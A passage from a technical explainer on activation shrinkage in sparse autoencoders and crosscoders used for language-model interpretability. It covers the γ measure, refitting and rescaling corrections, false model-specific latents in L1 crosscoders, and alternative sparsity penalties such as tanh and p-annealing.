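γ = 2 avg ‖x̂‖² / (avg ‖x̂‖² + avg ‖x‖² − avg ‖x̂ − x‖²).

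The definition has to rescale the reconstruction rather than the input. The multiple of the input that comes closest to the reconstruction is avg(x̂ · x)/avg ‖x‖², which is 9/25, or 0.36, for the unshrunk reconstruction (3, 0). Missing features lower that number as well as shrinkage, so it would be below 1 for any imperfect SAE, even an unbiased one. The distinction is easy to get wrong, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to correct their own derivation after the researcher Sam Marks found an error in it.

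Regression dilution doesn't lower γ either. If an encoder has learned the best multiplier for its noisy readings, rescaling all the activations by the same factor can't reduce the error further, so γ is 1 even though the activations are too small when the feature is present. A γ below 1 in a well-trained SAE is therefore a sign that the penalty is shrinking the activations.

### What γ leaves out

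γ is a single number for a whole SAE, and strong latents dominate it because it depends on squared lengths. Take two latents at right angles with true values of 9 and 1. With λ = 1, their activations become 8.5 and 0.5. The second latent has lost half of its activation, but γ is still 0.94. The SAE's offset c can hide shrinkage too. It is part of every reconstruction but carries no penalty, so a large offset pulls γ toward 1.

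Shrinkage changes the direction of the reconstruction as well as its length. In the same example, the error (0.5, 0.5) has a cosine of only 0.78 with the input (9, 1). This complicates one test of how much SAE error is due to shrinkage. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained a linear map to predict SAE errors from the activations of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. If the map only captured shrinkage, the paper argues, its predictions would point almost exactly along the input, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5, which is good evidence that the predictable part of the error is more than a uniform shortening of the reconstruction. It is weaker evidence against shrinkage in general, because taking the same amount off strong and weak latents can also give a cosine well below 1.

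### Measurements of γ

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured γ on standard and Gated SAEs for three language models, training SAEs with a range of penalty coefficients at each location. Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty only to the computation that decides which latents fire. The table gives some of the results for the attention output in layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The two designs normalise the loss differently, so their coefficients aren't comparable. The table therefore pairs each standard SAE with a Gated SAE that has a similar L0.

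| λ (standard SAE) | L0 (standard) | γ (standard) | L0 (Gated) | γ (Gated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 0.878 | 89.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 0.841 | 55.2 | 0.994 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 0.786 | 22.8 | 1.009 |
| 0.00006 | 18.7 | 0.759 | 18.7 | 1.016 |
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 10.1 | 0.997 |

As the derivation predicts, shrinkage gets worse as λ rises, but less than proportionally. At the lowest coefficient listed for this location, 0.00001, γ was 0.895, so raising λ ninefold made the shortfall less than three times as large. One likely reason is that a higher λ also turns off the weakest latents, and the stronger ones that remain lose a smaller share of their activation.

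The amount of shrinkage also depends on the part of the model. On Pythia-2.8B, γ for standard SAEs was between 0.75 and 0.93 on attention outputs, excluding one SAE with almost no active latents. It was between 0.88 and 0.99 on MLP outputs and between 0.92 and 1.02 on the residual stream. The offset c may account for more of the residual stream than of the other two, which would make its γ look better, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't report how much c accounts for. For Gated SAEs on the same model, γ was between 0.985 and 1.012 at all three sites.

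Some of the standard SAEs on Gemma-7B's residual stream had a γ well above 1, and one reached 2.18, so its reconstructions were more than twice as long as they should have been. An L1 penalty doesn't explain this. In nearly all of these SAEs, fewer than 15% of the latents were alive, so training had probably gone wrong in some other way. γ is only a good measure of shrinkage when the SAE has otherwise trained properly.

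*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) measured γ for SAEs on two small models with the same architecture, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. Both models have eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, and the SAEs read the residual stream after the sixth layer. γ was about 0.98 for chess and about 0.80 for Othello. For both games, Gated SAEs and SAEs with a different sparsity penalty had less shrinkage than standard ones. γ became unstable when L0 was close to zero. With hardly any latents active, the reconstruction is little more than the offset c, so γ no longer reflects the activations.

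Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference between the games may come from the models or the data. Their loss function may also contribute, because their standard SAEs minimise the length of the error instead of its square. This changes the derivation. Suppose that a latent should have activation g and that the SAE also leaves an error of length r at right angles to it, which the latent can't affect. The loss is

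√((f − g)² + r²) + λf,

and for λ below 1 and a large enough g, the best activation is

f = g − λr/√(1 − λ²).

The reduction is now proportional to r, the error that the SAE makes elsewhere, so the λ/2 rule doesn't apply to Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs. With λ = 0.1, the latent loses about 0.1 if r is 1 and about 0.5 if r is 5. If the rest of the reconstruction is perfect, the latent doesn't shrink. If SAEs reconstruct one game less accurately than the other, they would shrink activations more for that game at the same λ. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

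### Refitting the magnitudes

γ describes the reconstruction as a whole. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the activations more directly. They ran a trained SAE on an input, recorded which latents were active, and froze both that set and the decoder. They then adjusted only the non-zero activations to minimise the squared error, without a sparsity penalty and without letting any activation become negative. Statisticians have long used the same idea to correct the Lasso, by selecting variables with the penalty and then estimating their coefficients with less of it or none.

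*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) states the refitting problem exactly. If S is the set of active latents, D_S contains their decoder vectors, and y is the input minus the SAE's offset, the refitted activations are the list u that minimises

‖D_S u − y‖², with every entry of u at least zero.

At the solution, the remaining error has no component along the decoder vector of any latent with a positive activation, and activating a latent that is at zero would not reduce the error. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* checks both conditions numerically. Refitting can turn a latent off but can't turn a new one on, so L0 never increases.

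If the original activations minimised the L1 loss and all of them stay positive, refitting adds (λ/2) G⁻¹**1** to them, which is the amount the penalty removed. With a real SAE, refitting also corrects the encoder's own errors. Refitting can never increase the squared error, so the evidence for shrinkage is that activations tend to rise, not the lower error alone.

Gao and colleagues found that activations did go up on average in ReLU SAEs, which have an L1 penalty. In TopK SAEs, which don't, the changes were smaller and had no upward bias. This comparison also helps to rule out regression dilution from encoder noise as the main cause, because TopK SAEs have one-step encoders too and their activations should then also have gone up on average.

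Refitting also improved the language model's next-token predictions when Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This supports an earlier paper from Anthropic, *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning* (2024), in which Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues said they believed shrinkage was partly why their SAEs preserved less of a model's performance than they had hoped. But refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. Refitting doesn't change which latents are active or the directions of their decoder vectors, so the rest of the gap must come from differences in those.

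Bal repeated the test in 2026 on a small synthetic model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal compared two SAEs with 128 latents each, an L1 SAE with an average L0 of 4.23 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 4, on 5,000 held-out activation vectors. Refitting removed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's squared error and raised its active magnitudes by 22.5% on average. It removed 64.8% of the TopK SAE's error, but the average magnitude fell by only 0.05%.

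The TopK result shows how much refitting can improve an SAE that has no shrinkage on average. The improvement is partly due to the model's small size. Adjusting four activations in an 8-dimensional space can cancel about half of a completely random error, if negative activations are allowed. The same calculation gives only about 8% for an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active latents and 768 dimensions. The 91.2% for the L1 SAE is well above what chance would give, but it is not a good guide to how much refitting would help on a language model.

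Refitting also removes a different share of the L1 SAE's disadvantage in the toy model than in Gao and colleagues' results. Before refitting, Bal's L1 SAEs had an average loss of 0.0143, compared with 0.0106 for TopK. If the two percentages apply to these averages, refitting would lower them to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, making the L1 SAE more accurate than the TopK SAE. The L1 SAE's dictionary would still be worse. Across three training runs, the TopK SAEs had a decoder vector close to each of the 22 well-represented features (a cosine of at least 0.9), while the L1 SAEs had one for only 77% of them on average. Refitting doesn't change the decoder vectors, so it can't recover the missing features.

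## Whether shrunken magnitudes can be scaled back afterwards

Corrections after training remove most of the shrinkage in an SAE, but they close only a small part of the gap to SAEs that avoid shrinkage during training. This is because the L1 penalty not only makes activations too small but also affects which latents fire and which directions they write. In crosscoders, which compare two models, the penalty can shrink a decoder vector to zero, so that a concept both models share looks specific to one of them.

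### Fine-tuning without the penalty

Refitting finds new activations for each input separately and leaves the SAE itself unchanged. Wright and Sharkey tried a permanent correction. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m and gave every latent a scaling factor sᵢ, so that its contribution became sᵢfᵢdᵢ. They then trained the scaling factors and some of the other parameters on 100 million tokens, without the sparsity penalty.

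They measured the squared error and the perplexity gap. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, and the gap is the increase in perplexity when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. The table gives improvements averaged over the six layers for the variants that did not change the encoder.

| Trained along with the scaling factors | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
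|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Decoder vectors and offset | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Training the original SAEs for equally long with the penalty still in place produced gains of only 0.2% and 0.5%, so the larger gains don't come from extra training. Sparsity is also unchanged, because the same latents fire as before.

Tuning the decoder raised the ratio of reconstruction length to input length in the first five layers from between 0.84 and 0.89 to between 0.92 and 0.98. Missing features may account for the remaining shortfall. In the sixth layer, the ratio was already 0.995 and barely changed, but the squared error fell by 12%, the largest reduction in the six layers. So tuning must have improved more than the overall length of the reconstructions.

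Other researchers soon adopted the correction. The circuit-finding method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) includes a similar step, which tunes the decoder and one scaling factor per latent while the encoder stays fixed. This step happens after some latents are pruned, so it may repair damage from the pruning as well as shrinkage.

### Subtraction and multiplication

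A scaling factor can't fully undo shrinkage even for a single latent, because the penalty subtracts a constant from the activations and the factor multiplies them. Suppose a latent should have an activation of 1 on one input and 3 on another, and the penalty reduces these to 0.5 and 2.5. The best factor is about 1.23, which gives 0.62 and 3.08. This removes 69% of the squared error, but the weaker activation is still too small and the stronger one is now too large.

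Adding ½ back to the active values would restore them exactly, but a standard SAE has no parameter that changes only those values. The encoder offset determines both how strongly a latent fires and whether it fires at all. Raising it by ½ restores the active values but also turns the latent on for weak readings that the lower offset had kept at zero. This probably explains why all three variants that tuned encoder parameters made many more latents fire. Wright and Sharkey dropped these variants from the main comparison.

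In layer 5, after tuning the decoder, Wright and Sharkey found that weaker latents needed larger scaling factors (the correlation between the factor and the logarithm of activation strength was −0.71). This is expected if the penalty takes the same amount from every latent. Latents that fired more often also needed larger factors (the correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.79), although frequency should make no difference under that assumption. The correlation with frequency was still 0.65 after they controlled for strength.

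Regression dilution is a poor explanation, because it should affect rare latents most, and tuning the decoder can't fix the encoder noise that causes it. Overlap between latents is a possible cause, because the prediction assumes that latents don't interfere with each other, and overlap changes how much each one shrinks. Whatever the cause, multiplying all activations by the same factor would leave frequent, weak latents too small relative to the others.

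### Directions learned under the penalty

A stronger objection to correcting magnitudes afterwards is that the penalty can also change the directions the SAE learns during training. Suppose two features at right angles, each with strength 1, sometimes occur together. If the two decoder vectors point exactly along the features, reconstructing both takes activations that sum to 2. If each decoder vector turns 5° toward the other, activations that sum to about 1.85 are enough. This adds a squared error of about 0.008 on inputs that contain only one of the features.

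For small angles, the saving grows in proportion to the angle and the error grows with its square, so some rotation always lowers the loss if the features sometimes occur together. Rescaling can't remove the resulting error, because the error is at right angles to the decoder vector. Tuning the decoder vectors can help. In Wright and Sharkey's experiment, the tuned vectors had an average cosine of 0.983 with the originals, equivalent to a rotation of about 11°. The vectors of frequent, weak latents rotated the most.

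Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a control that separates magnitudes from directions. They trained standard SAEs on the MLP activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and froze all the weights. They then learned a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude, while the frozen encoder still determined which latents fired. This corrects magnitudes more completely than scaling alone, because the shift can add back a constant without turning any latent on. The corrected SAEs had the same architecture as Gated SAEs and differed only in that their directions came from standard training.

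The correction removed the shrinkage but only slightly improved the trade-off between L0 and the share of the language model's performance that the reconstructions preserve. Most of the gap to Gated SAEs remained. The refitting test by Gao and colleagues left a similar gap to TopK SAEs.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated SAEs learn better encoder and decoder directions. The control doesn't show how much each contributes, and it also holds fixed which latents fire. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents that raise L0 and add little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning that takes little compute might remove these latents and close some of the gap.

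A further experiment compared the decoder vectors alone by replacing each SAE's encoder with a stronger one, a search algorithm that picks latents and activations for one input at a time. The best standard dictionary was then only marginally worse than the best Gated one, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the encoders. That standard dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, and so from a fairly weak penalty. Standard dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 of about 10 did worse at almost every level of sparsity, even when the search could use only 10 latents. This fits the idea that a stronger penalty distorts the decoder directions more.

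Evidence from toy models is limited. In Bal's comparison, TopK SAEs recovered more features than L1 SAEs when about four latents were active per input, but both recovered only around a quarter of the features when eight or nine were active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the strong performance of TopK SAEs on synthetic data does not carry over to activations from Gemma-2-2B. On those activations, TopK SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder were competitive with fully trained ones on standard metrics, so these metrics may be a poor test of whether an SAE has learned the right directions.

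### Concepts that seem to belong to one model

Shrinkage can also change the answer to a research question. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that compares two models, such as a base language model and the chat model that developers made from it by further training. It computes a single set of activations from both models' activation vectors and then reconstructs each vector with separate decoder vectors. Latent j therefore has one activation fⱼ, a decoder vector uⱼ for the base model and another, vⱼ, for the chat model. The original version, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the penalty

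μ Σ fⱼ (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖).

Weighting by decoder length rules out cost-free rescaling, as it does in an SAE. The lengths also serve as the measurement. Researchers compute

½ (1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖)),

which is 1 if the base decoder vector is zero and ½ if the two lengths are equal. They call a latent chat-only if the value is at least 0.9, and they have taken such latents to be concepts that chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which the penalty can make this inference wrong.

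They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the loss uses squared errors with μ = 1. As in an SAE, the penalty subtracts ½ from each contribution, or all of it if the contribution is smaller than ½. The chat model's contribution becomes 2.5 and the base model's becomes 0, so the latent counts as chat-only although both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues write the loss with the length of each error instead of its square, which changes the cut-off but not the effect. The latent still has to fire to reconstruct the chat model's vector, so L0 doesn't fall. A scaling factor can't restore the base model's contribution, because any multiple of a zero vector is zero.

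The push toward zero comes from adding the two lengths. An ordinary SAE trained on both models' vectors joined end to end would use √(‖uⱼ‖² + ‖vⱼ‖²) instead. If vⱼ has length 1, lengthening uⱼ from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the square root by only 0.005. The sum is useful because it encourages latents that belong clearly to one model, but it also pushes the latent for a shared concept that is weak in one model toward belonging only to the other.

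The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when a crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. With an activation of 2 and decoder vectors of length 1, a shared latent adds 2(1 + 1) = 4 to the sum in the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent give the same reconstructions and together also add 4, even though L0 has doubled. Splitting can also save space in the dictionary. If a concept sometimes occurs in both models and sometimes in only one, a clear description needs three latents (one shared, one chat-only and one base-only), while two separate latents cover all the cases at the same penalty.

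### Finding the false differences

To detect these problems, Minder and colleagues adapted Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors into a test called latent scaling. For a chat-only latent, they take the contribution fⱼvⱼ and find the number β by which to multiply it so that it comes as close as possible to some target vector y across the data:

β = Σ fⱼ (vⱼ · y) / (‖vⱼ‖² Σ fⱼ²),

where both sums run over inputs. They compute β with the base model's vectors as the target, then with the chat model's, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

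Two other targets identify the cause. The first is the error that remains when latent j is left out of the reconstruction. A high ratio for this target indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model contains the concept but the crosscoder has failed to reconstruct it. The second is the reconstruction itself. A high ratio for this target indicates latent decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept.

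Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs and has no L1 penalty. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical input. The researchers also compared four other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents seemed specific to the fine-tuned model based on their decoder lengths, and how many of those were false according to latent scaling, which gave them a ratio above 0.6.

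| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently specific | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

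About half or more of the apparent differences in every L1 crosscoder were false. The zeros for BatchTopK in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, since a crosscoder that identifies no specific latents can't identify any false ones. Decoder length also misses many real differences in BatchTopK crosscoders. On Gemma 2 2B, it picked out 134 latents, while 979 had both ratios below 0.4. The L1 crosscoder had 201 such latents.

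There is also direct evidence of latent decoupling in the L1 crosscoder, where Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. However, about 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so many may be concepts that the two models represent alike but use differently. The pairs can account for only a small part of the 2,132 false latents, but decoupling can also spread a concept over several base latents, which a search for matching pairs would miss.

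Complete shrinkage was worse for latents that fired often. Among chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, firing frequency and the error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83, while the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. The link with frequency in Pythia-70m was in the same direction, although the two experiments measure different things.

### Correcting the labels instead of the latents

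Minder and colleagues then tested whether the selected latents affect behaviour. They added the chat contributions of chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. With every latent included, the L1 crosscoder captured about as much of the change in behaviour as the BatchTopK one. Both reduced the difference in predictions by 78% over the first nine tokens measured in each reply.

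The two crosscoders differed when they chose latents by decoder length. They took the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific in each crosscoder and split them in half by this measure. For BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. For L1, the supposedly more specific half did no better than the other. When they ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK. A correction after training can thus identify which L1 latents matter, but it can't restore the missing base decoder vectors or recombine concepts that the crosscoder has split.

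BatchTopK avoids both problems because shortening a decoder vector no longer lowers a penalty, and splitting a shared concept uses two of the limited active latents instead of one. Later studies of model differences, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), use BatchTopK instead of L1 for these reasons.

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error more than one that lowers it by 1 in a single model, so latents that represent real differences can go unselected. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed their tests. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests another remedy from earlier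 work, which reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared concepts. The reserved latents have identical decoder vectors in both models and can fire more often than the others, which leaves the remaining 90% freer to represent differences.

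## Penalties that charge less for large magnitudes

An L1 penalty shrinks strong latents because its slope stays the same however large the activation is. A penalty that rises steeply near zero and flattens out for large activations removes most of this shrinkage. However, rescaling can still lower the penalty without worsening the reconstruction, and the result of training depends more on the initial activations. Results in practice are mixed, and a lower L0 has sometimes come with latents that are harder to interpret.

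### Slope and shrinkage

Take a single unit-norm latent that should have activation g, and replace the L1 term λf with a general penalty P(f). The loss is (f − g)² + P(f). If the latent stays on, the best activation satisfies

f = g − P′(f)/2,

where P′(f) is the slope of the penalty at f. The activation therefore falls short by half the slope, which for L1 is always λ/2. A penalty that is nearly flat at f leaves the activation almost unchanged.

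SAE researchers have tried Lp penalties with p below 1, logarithms and the tanh function:

- λf^p, with slope λp f^(p−1)
- λ log(f + ε), with slope λ/(f + ε), where ε is a small constant
- λ tanh(cf), with slope λc(1 − tanh²(cf))

Statisticians had already developed penalties of this shape to reduce the bias of the Lasso. Fan and Li's SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation, 2001) has slope λ up to f = λ, then slope (aλ − f)/(a − 1) until f reaches aλ, and slope zero after that, with a usually set to 3.7. Zhang's MCP (minimax concave penalty, 2010) is λf − f²/(2b) up to f = bλ and constant after that, so its slope falls linearly from λ to zero.

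The table gives the reduction for latents that end up with an activation of 1, 3 or 10, with λ = 1.

| Penalty | Reduction at f = 1 | Reduction at f = 3 | Reduction at f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √f (Lp with p = ½) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| log(1 + f) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| tanh(f) | 0.21 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| MCP, b = 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

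Lp and logarithmic penalties always leave some shrinkage, while SCAD and MCP leave none above a cut-off.

The adaptive Lasso, which Zou published in 2006, gets a similar result in two stages. It first estimates each coefficient, then runs the Lasso, weighting each one's penalty by 1 divided by a power of the size of its first estimate. With a power of 1 and λ = 1, a coefficient first estimated at 10 shrinks by 0.05 and one first estimated at 1 shrinks by 0.5. The second stage is convex, so it has no separate local minima, but its result depends on a reasonable first estimate.

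When latents overlap, a penalty that flattens at large magnitudes can make strong activations too large. For example, if two active latents have a cosine of 0.5, and the penalty is flat for the strong one but has a slope of 1 for the weak one, the weak activation falls by 0.67 and the strong one rises by 0.33. This happens because increasing the strong activation replaces part of the weak latent's contribution without adding to the penalty.

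### Decoder lengths still matter

Like L1, all of these penalties need a limit on the length of decoder vectors. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* for a linear decoder and any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero. With tanh, for example, dividing an activation of 2 by 100 and multiplying its decoder vector by 100 lowers the penalty from 0.96 to 0.02 without changing the output.

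A penalty that flattens out at large activations weakens the incentive to rescale. If a latent's activation were always 10, decreasing it slightly would barely lower a tanh penalty. But a latent's activation varies across inputs, and rescaling still lowers the penalty on inputs where the activation is on the steep part of the curve.

Penalties that rise more slowly at large magnitudes, such as tanh, are also more sensitive than L1 to the scale of the inputs. Rescaling the inputs under L1 is equivalent to changing λ, but under tanh it also changes which activations count as large. If the inputs become a hundred times smaller, most activations may fall near zero, where tanh is nearly linear and the penalty shrinks them as L1 does.

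### Useful latents stuck at zero

With a fixed decoder and an L1 penalty, finding the activations for each input is a convex problem, so gradient descent on them can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A penalty whose slope decreases at larger magnitudes removes this guarantee.

Suppose a latent should have an activation of 2, and the loss is (f − 2)² + √f. The best activation is about 1.81, where the loss is 1.38. The loss at zero is 4, but zero is also a local minimum because the slope of √f becomes infinite there. If the activation starts above about 0.016, gradient descent takes it to 1.81. If it starts lower, gradient descent takes it to zero, and the useful latent stays off on that input. Every Lp penalty with p below 1 has this problem, however useful the latent is. A penalty with a finite slope at zero has it only when that slope is more than twice the target activation. But λ log(f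 + ε) has a slope of λ/ε at zero, so it is almost as bad when ε is very small.

Lu and colleagues study these local minima for a single input and an SAE with as many latents as input dimensions, d. The decoder directions are fixed and at right angles, but training can change the decoder lengths, which weight decay keeps from growing without limit. They prove that, for any positive penalty coefficients, some inputs give the loss 2^d separate local minima. Each latent can settle at zero or at a useful value, independently of the others, so ten dimensions give 1,024 combinations.

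The result covers L1 as well as concave penalties such as the logarithm. L1 is convex, but the adjustable decoder lengths create extra minima. As the earlier weight decay calculation showed, L1 combined with decay on the decoder acts like a penalty with a power of 2/3, whose slope is infinite at zero. With unit-norm decoder vectors, the extra minima disappear for L1 but not for √f. The proof doesn't establish how often training ends in a poor minimum.

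Lu and colleagues also trained SAEs with both penalties. On images of handwritten digits, the logarithmic penalty produced a clear gap between active and inactive latents, while L1 produced a continuous spread of values. The logarithmic penalty also gave a slightly lower error (9.84 compared with 10.4) and slightly fewer active latents (18.5 compared with 19.1). But a closer approximation to L0 doesn't guarantee a lower L0 after training. On activations from a Pythia language model, the logarithmic penalty lowered the error by about 2% but used an average of 58.2 active latents, compared with 38.2 for L1.

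### Lowering p during training

Karvonen and colleagues avoid some of the bad minima by starting with an L1 penalty and lowering its exponent p during training, a method they call p-annealing. They keep p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then reduce it steadily to 0.2 by the end, with unit-norm decoder vectors throughout. In their early experiments, training with a low p from the start tended to get stuck.

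Changing p changes the total penalty on the same activations, so the coefficient λ has to change too. After each change in p, Karvonen and colleagues rescale λ so that the total penalty on recent activations stays the same. When they kept λ constant, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a constant p.

On the chess and Othello models, p-annealing consistently did better than a constant L1 penalty. It reduced shrinkage about as much as Gated SAEs and matched them on coverage, which measures how well each known fact about the board can be identified from its best latent. Gated SAEs sometimes preserved more of the model's performance, but they need 50% more computation per input.

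The drawback of these penalties is that they push weak latents strongly toward zero. At p = 0.2, the penalty is about 250 times as steep at an activation of 0.01 as at an activation of 10. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that only about 73% of latents stayed alive with p-annealing on Pythia-160M. Almost all stayed alive when the researchers combined p-annealing with their own method, which corrects mismatches between encoder and decoder vectors. The pressure on weak latents may have contributed to the deaths, but L1 SAEs often have many dead latents too.

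### The tanh penalty at Anthropic

Jermyn and colleagues tried the penalty (A/B) tanh(Bf) in early 2024, where f is a latent's activation. Its slope at zero is A, so it pushes barely active latents toward zero as hard as an L1 penalty with λ = A, but it has almost no effect on strongly active ones. At the same L0, the resulting SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, often by a wide margin.

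But the latents were much harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues traced this to many latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They tried a wide range of values for A and B and several small changes to the SAE, but none solved the problem, and they put the approach aside.

The frequent latents seen under the tanh penalty had no firm explanation. One idea is that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. Under tanh, a latent never adds more than A/B to the penalty on any token, so a latent that fires strongly on many tokens is penalised much less than under L1. But if only the total push toward lower activations mattered, a strong enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the frequent latents, and it didn't.

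Anthropic later returned to tanh in a different setup. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, combine it with a learned activation threshold for each latent and use the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c fᵢ‖dᵢ‖),

with c = 4. Including the decoder length rules out cost-free rescaling. They also scale the inputs to an average length of √n, as Olah and colleagues did. At that scale the penalty is almost flat for most useful contributions, since at a length of 1 its slope is already down to about 0.1% of its value at zero.

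However, the slope near zero is very steep. It is 80 with their default of λ = 20, compared with 5 for the L1 penalty that Olah and colleagues suggested. Suppose a latent should contribute a vector of length 10. Turning it on would reduce the squared error by 100 and add only 20 to the penalty. But if its contribution starts below about 0.33, the penalty pushes it to zero. Conerly and colleagues increase λ gradually from zero throughout training, which should let useful latents grow before this push becomes strong. They also add a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which they found extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

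Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used the same form of penalty for cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Each latent has a decoder vector for every layer it writes to, and the penalty uses the length of the single vector formed by concatenating them. The largest transcoder had 30 million latents and was trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the tanh penalty is usable at scale. But Conerly and colleagues did not test all their choices separately, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

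### Smoothed counts and ratios

A forum post, *Research Report*, compares several SAE penalties on a small model trained to predict Othello moves. One is a smoothed version of L0, which replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep S-shaped curve. The post scores each SAE by how many of 180 facts about the board (such as whether a given square is empty) have a latent that identifies them well. The best SAE with smoothed L0 had such latents for 38 facts, compared with 29 for L1 and one for an SAE without a penalty.

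The smoothed count didn't make that SAE very sparse, though. On average, 32.6% of its activations were above 1. The search for good settings was also limited, and the post presents the comparison as a way to find methods worth studying further.

The worst penalty in the comparison, with 21 good latents, was the square of a ratio. The ratio of L1 to L2 divides the sum of the activations by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is the basis of Hoyer sparsity, which rescales it for a vector with n entries as

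(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1).

This is 0 when all the entries are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. Dividing every activation by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so at least this form of rescaling can't lower the penalty.

The L1/L2 ratio can fall without any latent turning off. The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have an L1 of 4 and an L2 of 2, so their ratio is 2. For (10, 1, 1, 1) the ratio is 13/√103, or about 1.28, although four latents are still active. That is lower than the ratio for two equal activations, which is about 1.41. The ratio can therefore be lowered by making activations more unequal as well as by having fewer active latents.

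If decoder vectors can have any length, training can produce this inequality without changing the reconstruction. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), it can divide three of the activations by 10 and make their decoder vectors ten times longer. The new activations, (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), also have a ratio of 1.28. Rescaling leaves a ratio penalty unchanged only when it affects every latent equally, so the penalty still needs unit-norm decoder vectors or activations weighted by decoder length.

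With fixed decoder lengths, lowering the ratio does cost some accuracy, but the bias now goes in both directions. The slope of the ratio with respect to fᵢ is

(1/L2)(1 − fᵢ L1/L2²).

The penalty's slope with respect to an activation is negative when that activation is above L2²/L1, which is about 7.9 for (10, 1, 1, 1), so the penalty pushes the 10 up and the three 1s down. For (1, 1, 1, 1) every slope is zero, so the penalty doesn't push any latent toward zero until the activations become unequal.

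### Adaptive weights and dead latents

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that dead latents and shrinkage both come from the geometry of the L1 problem. An SAE's encoder has to approximate the best L1 solution in a single step. When decoder vectors overlap heavily, a small change in the input can cause a large change in that solution, which a simple encoder can't follow. Latents whose encoder scores become negative on every input then stop receiving gradients and die.

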